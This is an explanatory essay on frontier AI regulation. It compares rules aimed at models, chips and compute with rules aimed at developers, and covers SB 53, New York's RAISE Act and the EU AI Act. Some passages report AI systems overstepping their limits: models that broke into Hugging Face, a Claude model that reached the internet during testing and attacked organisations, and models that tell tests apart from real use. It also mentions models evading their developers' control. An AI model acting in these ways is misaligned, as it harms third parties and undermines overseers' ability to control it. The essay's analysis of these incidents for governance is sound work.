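# Regulating AI capabilities versus regulating the people who build them

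## What a rule can aim at: models, companies and people

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worry is that such a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that its operators could lose control of it. A government that wants to reduce those risks has to choose what to regulate. A capability-targeted rule applies to a model, the numbers that make it up, its measured abilities or the computing power behind it, while a developer-targeted rule applies to a company, professional or staff member that builds AI.

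Legislatures are already making this choice. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI. New York amended its law in March 2026, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the amended version as close to California's. Knowing how a company builds a frontier model helps show what such laws can regulate.

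### How developers make and run a frontier model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from a computing provider. In both cases, the chips are physical goods that someone sells, so a government can control the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department issued a new rule of this kind in November 2026.

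During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs.

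Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months. A rule based on training compute can apply before a run begins because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers estimate the figure in advance for their own budgets.

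Pre-training produces a rough "base model". Staff then refine it with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They test the model between rounds of this training, and regulators can also base a rule on the scores. The US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to set a classified benchmark of hacking ability that decides which models count as "covered" (summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). However, the safety report warns that test results before release do not reliably predict what a model does in the world, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

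Training a model produces, in effect, a very large file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet. Every request then passes through machines the developer controls, so it can filter requests or cut off a customer. It can also publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall the model after that, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer may also use a model only inside the company, where outsiders see very little of it.

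Securing a model's weights does not fully protect its abilities, because a developer can train another model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. The safety report cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such outputs.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten such firms in the United States. A regulator could know each of them, which makes the company a practical target. Each company also has insiders, people with authorised access who could steal, leak or sabotage, for example by copying the weights or tampering with a safety test. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that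 vets new hires badly and has its safety systems sabotaged as a result, a failure that no rule about the properties of models would address.

### The targets side by side

Capability-targeted rules cover chips, training runs, weights and measured abilities, while developer-targeted rules cover companies, professionals and staff. The table gives one rule or proposal for each target.

| Target | Rule or proposal | What brings it into play | What follows |
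| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | US Commerce Department rule of November 2026, reported by Johnson | Sale of US AI chips to third-party data centres abroad | Restrictions for arms-embargoed nations; licences for five more countries |
| Training runs | EU AI Act, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Default classification as a "systemic risk" model, with added duties |
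| Weights | SB 53, from the California Legislature | A model above 10^26 FLOP and a developer with revenue above $500 million | The developer must publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| Measured abilities | US executive order of June 2026, summarised by Davis Wright Tremaine | A result above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The developer may give the government early access for up to 30 days |
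| Companies | Illustrative statute by Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development | Left open, from disclosure to constant inspection |
| Individual professionals | Formal training for operators, a nuclear-plant rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as conceivable for AI | Doing a sensitive job | Intensive training |
| Staff with access | The "deemed export" rule in US export law | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States | The release counts as an export to that person's country and may need a licence |

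The entry for individual professionals is the weakest. Ball and Ramakrishnan take it from nuclear power, along with security clearances for personnel, as an example of the strict end of what a government might do, and they do not endorse it. The entry for weights is meant to protect a file, but it applies only to companies of a certain size and places the duty on the company.

### Trigger and substance

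Separating a rule's trigger from its substance resolves that oddity. The trigger determines whom or what the rule covers, and the substance is what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on this distinction throughout their paper, because the trigger can be a feature of a model while the substance governs a firm, or the reverse. They prefer entity-based regulation, in which the trigger is a feature of the company, such as its yearly research spending.

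SB 53, in force since January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), is the clearest working example of a law that targets both models and companies. Coverage depends mainly on the model. A developer comes under the act once it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Covered developers count as "large" and have heavier duties if they and their affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million.

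The law mostly regulates how the company behaves. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties" and makes sure, through internal governance, that the framework is carried out. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. Every developer above the compute threshold, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of these developers may retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger.

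A firm with revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to meet all of these requirements. A start-up with the same model and revenue of $50 million would have to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a shorter report when it releases a model, but it would not need a safety framework. A firm with revenue of $2 billion whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duties under the act, however careless it was with its weights or its staff.

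Someone can therefore object to a rule's trigger and still accept its requirements. They might think 10^26 is the wrong threshold but 15 days is the right deadline for reporting an incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before SB 53 passed, took roughly this view of mixed designs. They expected a model-based trigger to have its usual problems, but thought the combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

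The choice of trigger also limits what a rule can require, because some triggers can be measured earlier than others. Bommasani and colleagues sort triggers into four kinds: features of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of development (including compute), features of the model (such as a score on finding software vulnerabilities) and impact (such as the number of commercial users). A developer can estimate compute before training, but it gets test scores only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way cannot sensibly depend on a number that becomes known a year after the data was used. They advise starting from the aim of the rule. If a legislature wants to spare small firms, it can use headcount or revenue as the trigger, and if it fears misuse of a particular ability, it can use a test for that ability.

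### Before the harm or after it

Rules also differ in when they take effect. Export licences, staff clearances and required safety plans apply before anything has gone wrong, while a lawsuit for damages comes afterwards, although the prospect of one may change conduct earlier.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, combined planning requirements with liability for harm. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe its final form, developers would have had to submit plans for testing for and mitigating "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sought money from a developer whose breach of that duty caused one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the planning and reporting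 requirements but dropped the duty of care and the liability for harm. The state can fine a company for breaking the act's requirements, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the act imposes no downstream liability on developers.

The pairing has since returned in a Senate draft of September 2026, which combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The blocking power targets capabilities and applies before release, while the duty of care targets developers and would mostly matter in court after an injury. Damages more or less have to target developers, since a model cannot pay them. But a government can also act against a model after harm by ordering its withdrawal, so timing and target are separate choices.

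### Regulating uses instead

Some people would regulate how AI is used rather than models or the companies that build them. The UK government took this position in a 2022 policy paper, quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), which held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and left existing regulators to handle their own sectors. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues for a version of this approach by comparing AI to driving. Inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph are more dangerous than careful drivers taking heavy pickup trucks down a city street at 10 mph, and the same speed limits apply to both. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a huge one that never leaves the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a model's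 tendency to deceive arises in training, which rules on use don't cover, and that users can rarely detect it. They also doubt that rules on use impose only a light burden. Under a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, a business might have had to write an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they will use the models but not how they fail. The EU AI Act accordingly divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Rules on use seem well suited to problems like a biased hiring tool but poorly suited to problems like stolen model weights.

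### Two tests and three precedents

A rule is effective if it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. It can fail by missing the dangerous systems or people, by being easy to evade, or by working only until somebody abroad builds the same thing. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few concluded that they were.

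A rule is legitimate if it is lawful, fair and open to challenge. The body imposing it needs legal authority, the burden should be proportionate to the risk, and those subject to the rule should be able to learn the reasons and contest them before someone independent. A rule can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. A secret benchmark might sort models very accurately but leave a developer no way to dispute its result, while a fair statute might cover the wrong firms.

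AI rules are too new to have much of a record on either test, so some of the evidence has to come from older fields. Encryption is the nearest precedent for controlling models. In the 1990s the US government required export licences for encryption software, which anyone could copy, and programmers challenged the requirement in court. Medicine is the precedent for licensing individuals, since governments have long decided who may practise, while courts separately judge doctors' mistakes. Nuclear work is the precedent for vetting staff. Employers there screen people because a single insider can do enormous damage.

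## The case for controlling models and computing power

People who want rules on models and computing power believe that danger comes from what a system can do. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon has that ability however careful the company that trained it was, and keeps it if someone steals the weights. A rule on the model also spares officials from judging anyone's character. They need to know how much computation went into a training run, or how the model scored on a test, and they can apply the same standard to every firm, whether or not they trust it.

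Supporters of these controls also want governments to act early. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have tended to regulate after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator, the FAA, in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed financial regulation only after the unemployment rate had peaked at 10%. They worry that people might not recover from a first disaster involving a system more intelligent than humans.

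Rules that apply before a model is built can't depend on its test scores. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that basing rules on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but settles for computing power, which has tracked ability fairly well as models have grown. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why governments can control computing power. Large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A government can stop someone from buying advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations a training run performs. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control in these ways.

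The chips also come from only a few companies. Belfield compares the chips with goods that have both civilian and military uses and are therefore controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

### Compute thresholds

A developer can work out whether a training run will cross a compute threshold from two design choices, the count of parameters (roughly, the weights) and the count of tokens (word fragments) in the training data:

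compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is an approximation. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

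That is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Training a model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and reach the US one after about 41 trillion.

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the act presumes that it has them once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative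 or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must then consider criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. This partly answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, since crossing the threshold mostly determines which providers have to explain why their models don't pose systemic risk.

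Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as under review. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

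The act has a lower tier as well. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission, and *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four further duties:

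- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure

A company can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, or it can satisfy the Commission in some other way.

"Adequately" is a vague standard. Belfield would make security requirements more specific and stricter as models improve, perhaps using five levels defined by the research institute RAND. He wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

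The US order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, describe their security and share safety test results. Cloud providers had to report clusters with fast networking between the chips and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full use, so the cluster threshold covered the places where a reportable run could happen. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still takes it as evidence that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but notes that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check the figures companies supply.

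### The EU's powers and their first use

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce risks. It says it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit therefore applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million, and a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

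So far, the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, and in October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

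It isn't clear that the act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the duties begin only when a model reaches the market, they won't help catch dangerous systems during the period when the developer is running the model and knows least about it.

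The Commission may also lack the people to use its powers fully. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Outside experts and whistleblowers may help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

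### Chips and cloud accounts

A compute threshold works only if someone learns about the training run. Export controls act earlier, on the supply of chips. In October 2022 and October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels. Sellers must check a chip's specifications against the control list and get a licence before shipping any chip on it. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, because a country that could not buy the chips might otherwise make its own. Officials still need to know where a chip goes after the sale, and Ansari notes that the controls do not provide a way to find out.

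Belfield also wants to use access to chips as an incentive. A company could acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted oversight. Internationally, he proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The appeal is that a regulator would not have to catch and punish every violator, because a company that refused oversight would not get the chips.

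Someone who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, so defenders of this approach would also regulate cloud providers, with rules modeled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A provider would check who a large customer is, who owns it, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing power for, then count the chip-hours the customer uses. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim in which a provider sets warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

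A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 28 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. If a provider set its first warning at a tenth of that threshold, a customer renting 10,000 such chips would trigger it in under 12 days. Providers already collect most of the data they would need, because they use it for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Ansari sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty with identity checks, because a customer could split a job among several of them.

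These checks look at people, but a provider can establish who a customer is without judging how responsible its engineers are. They are therefore only slightly at odds with the idea that rules on objects need no judgement of anyone's character. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation, list identity checks for very large users among the relatively light duties a government could impose.

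### Checks built into the chip

Hardware could eventually do some of this counting. Ansari compares several designs for chips that record how many operations they perform. In one, a manufacturer adds thousands of small security blocks to each chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and the chip needs a valid licence to keep running. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

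Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case together with the AI chip. This processor keeps the count by monitoring the instructions and data that pass in and out. It would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole design would depend on one component, and nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that H100s already contain, but engineers designed those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

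An auditor might not need to check every chip in a data centre. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Little of this is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that wide deployment would take another four years, so the system would take five and a half to eight years even if work started at once. Chip manufacturing might be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the hardware. Ansari also argues for a security standard short of perfect protection, under which inspectors could tell if someone had tampered with a chip, much as nuclear inspectors look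 for signs of tampering.

### Approval before training or release

The strictest proposals would require a developer to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a government veto that depends on the results. Their main example is US drug regulation. A firm develops a molecule and tests it on animals, then on people, first for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers and then for safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The firm submits a very large dossier, and the FDA decides whether to let it sell the drug. After approval, the FDA can still demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

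The FDA's veto affects what drug firms do long before the final decision. A firm expects the FDA to want stronger evidence than the firm itself would, so it runs more tests. It also cares about its reputation with the FDA, because new drugs are more profitable than old ones and it will apply again.

Aircraft and nuclear reactors also need approval at more than one stage, though the stages differ. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves its production. A company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Mark and Scher use these precedents to propose requiring approval at three points in AI development: before training, before publishing the weights and before offering access over the internet. It makes sense to separate the last two because only publication is irreversible. A regulator might reasonably let a developer run a model on its own servers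 but forbid it to publish the weights.

Belfield would phase in government approval more gradually. Developers would start by notifying the government of a planned training run. Later, they might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators already prepare. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A regulator would make a similar decision at release, and could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The EU's Article 55, by contrast, does not require developers to get permission before release.

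Carpenter and Ezell are much less confident that the drug model would work for AI. Drug regulators deal with a definite molecule and usually know where to look for harm, for example in the liver. An AI product is harder to define, and nobody can give a meaningful probability for many of the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but think regulators would first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of AI regulation. Toner and Fist similarly report that licences for training would be difficult to implement, and recommend starting with reports to the government on what developers are building.

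### The burdens defenders accept

Defenders accept that developers would have to spend money and time complying with these rules. Belfield thinks this is fair because the rules would affect so few companies, each of which carries out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. These companies already assess the risks of such an expensive project, so he expects the extra cost to be a small fraction of their development spending. Most small developers would fall below the threshold, which Toner and Fist also consider good for competition.

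Some harmless models would face scrutiny because they used a lot of compute. The EU lets the provider argue its case, but the provider still has to show that its model is safe. Companies would also have to reveal commercially valuable information, but Article 55 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, and the proposed cloud and chip monitoring would mostly count operations without reading anyone's code.

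Approval would be a heavier burden because it could delay or block a useful model. Mark and Scher think fair procedures can protect developers, but worry that the usual rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI. If a regulator took a year to settle a testing standard, developers might no longer be building the models it was written for.

Export controls are harder to defend as fair to individuals. A laboratory in a restricted country loses access to the same chips as a weapons programme does, however careful the laboratory is. To address this, Belfield proposes that a restricted country could regain access by adopting certified safeguards. The international agency that checked them would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

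The argument from cost depends on frontier training staying expensive. If a university group could train a dangerous model cheaply, a threshold low enough to cover it would also impose these duties on people without the staff or money to meet them. Belfield accepts that major improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered computers, would make his proposals much less compelling.

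## The case for regulating the companies

A frontier developer may release several models a year and keep changing them after release. Its owners and the rough size of its research budget change much more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan build their case for entity-based regulation on this difference. They would give any company that does enough frontier research legal duties covering how it trains, tests, stores and deploys its systems, and what those systems can do. Rules on models and uses would remain, in a smaller role.

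### Banks and drugs

US regulators approve drugs one by one, whoever makes them, but many of the rules for banks depend on features of the bank, such as its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this difference is justified. Developing a drug takes years, the process hardly changes from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so it makes sense to watch the bank continuously.

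Supporters of regulating the companies argue that frontier AI resembles banking. Hundreds of millions of people and businesses may rely on one AI system. A user may find a way around its safeguards, or a web page with hidden instructions may cause it to reveal private data. Even if the system passed every test before release, the damage will depend on how closely the developer monitors it and how fast the developer reacts. Problems can also spread within the company. If a developer uses a model with flawed aims to build the next model or to monitor the company's own security, the flaw can affect systems that looked fine when tested separately.

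The comparison works best for models that stay on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is more like a drug that has already shipped.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data. The activity must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling the models to do a wide range of intellectual tasks and to reason or adapt at least about as well as a typical human. A "covered frontier developer" is any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, a new company with a budget that large would have duties before it had spent the money.

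The wording is only illustrative. A legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two measures.

Supporters of regulating companies expect a trigger based on research spending to need fewer updates than one based on training compute, which they think already misses some capable small models. Legislators with no technical training can understand a research budget. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups and lets regulators, who have few experts, concentrate on a handful of firms. If the trigger were dangerous abilities instead, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

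Spending is still a proxy, though. A firm that spent $950 million last year and plans to spend the same this year would have no duties, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. The approach relies on such cases being rare while leading systems cost so much to build.

### What rules on models miss

Some dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from the properties of any model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Or the company might quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures. In all of these cases, its models could pass every test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider regulating dangerous algorithms directly, but a legislature would struggle to describe them in advance, and the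 description might reveal secrets.

Other dangers come from combining models. A company might have a very capable AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, plus a much weaker model trained on hazardous biological data. Each might be acceptable alone, but someone could use them together. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of them large enough to be covered by a compute threshold.

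These examples show that rules on models leave gaps, but a regulator who watches companies could miss the same things. An inspector might not notice that a safety committee has stopped meeting. The company would need a duty to report such changes, and somebody would need to check that it did.

### From disclosure to constant inspection

Entity-based regulation could be light or very strict. A light version would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests its systems, how it watches for insider threats and how it uses powerful models internally. A stricter law might require a plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with site licences, continuous inspection and security clearances. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse only transparency requirements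 of some kind, and say they may disagree with each other about the rest.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how disclosure would work better under their approach. If a company must publish a report for each new model, somebody has to decide what counts as new. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Their approach avoids that question by requiring a company to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. The company would also have to report any major decision in between that was likely to add substantial capability or risk.

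According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering another idea from finance: a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules. A company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court, so the arrangement would do well on the test of legitimacy. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that the body would produce stifling rules. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees the securities sector, as evidence that such a body can keep pace with its industry.

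### Firms that split and firms that lag

A developer could evade a spending trigger by splitting into smaller companies. One that spends $1.6 billion a year, for example, could set up two firms that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, or treat several bankrupt companies as one, and banking regulators have tests for common control. Evasion would also be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing, but their sample definition has no clause on related companies, and a legislature would do well to add one.

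Ball and Ramakrishnan find dangerous developers behind the frontier a much harder problem. If dangerous abilities spread so widely that models well short of the best could help many people build biological weapons, they think regulating the leading firms would still be necessary but might not be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risk. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms posed the danger, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. The measure they support with confidence is heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier AI for defence.

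California's legislature knowingly left the same gap. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may someday pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### The hybrid laws in California and New York

SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use models to identify companies, then mostly regulate what those companies do. New York amended its act in March 2026 to adopt California's two tests, which are 10^26 operations for coverage and $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original act had defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so the amendment moved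 New York away from the kind of trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

A revenue test and a spending test can cover different companies. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors to spend on research, but only $100 million in revenue, would easily meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. It would not count as large under the state laws, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

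The laws aim to prevent "catastrophic risk". As the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
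- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose such a risk and whether its safeguards are good enough, both before release and before extensive internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it somewhat harder to drop safeguards unnoticed.

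Both states let each company choose its own standards and then hold it to them. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. A vague framework is harder to break, which weakens this approach. New York seems to have tried to limit this problem. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's SB 53 requires it only to describe how it "approaches" each one.

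The laws differ in several other ways.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
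| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay towards the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | No protection specific to frontier AI |
| Further rules | No comparable rule-making power | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting duties |
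| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at accredited New York colleges |

New York's disclosure statement is the most purely company-based part of either law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one. The statement must name the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement is much lighter than a licence, because the company has to identify itself but doesn't have to prove it is competent.

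The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU AI Act. The penalty clauses in both states also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face these fines.

California and New York lawmakers dropped stronger duties from their AI legislation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. New York's amended act no longer requires a yearly independent audit or prohibits a large developer from deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. AEI argues that mandatory transparency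 is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

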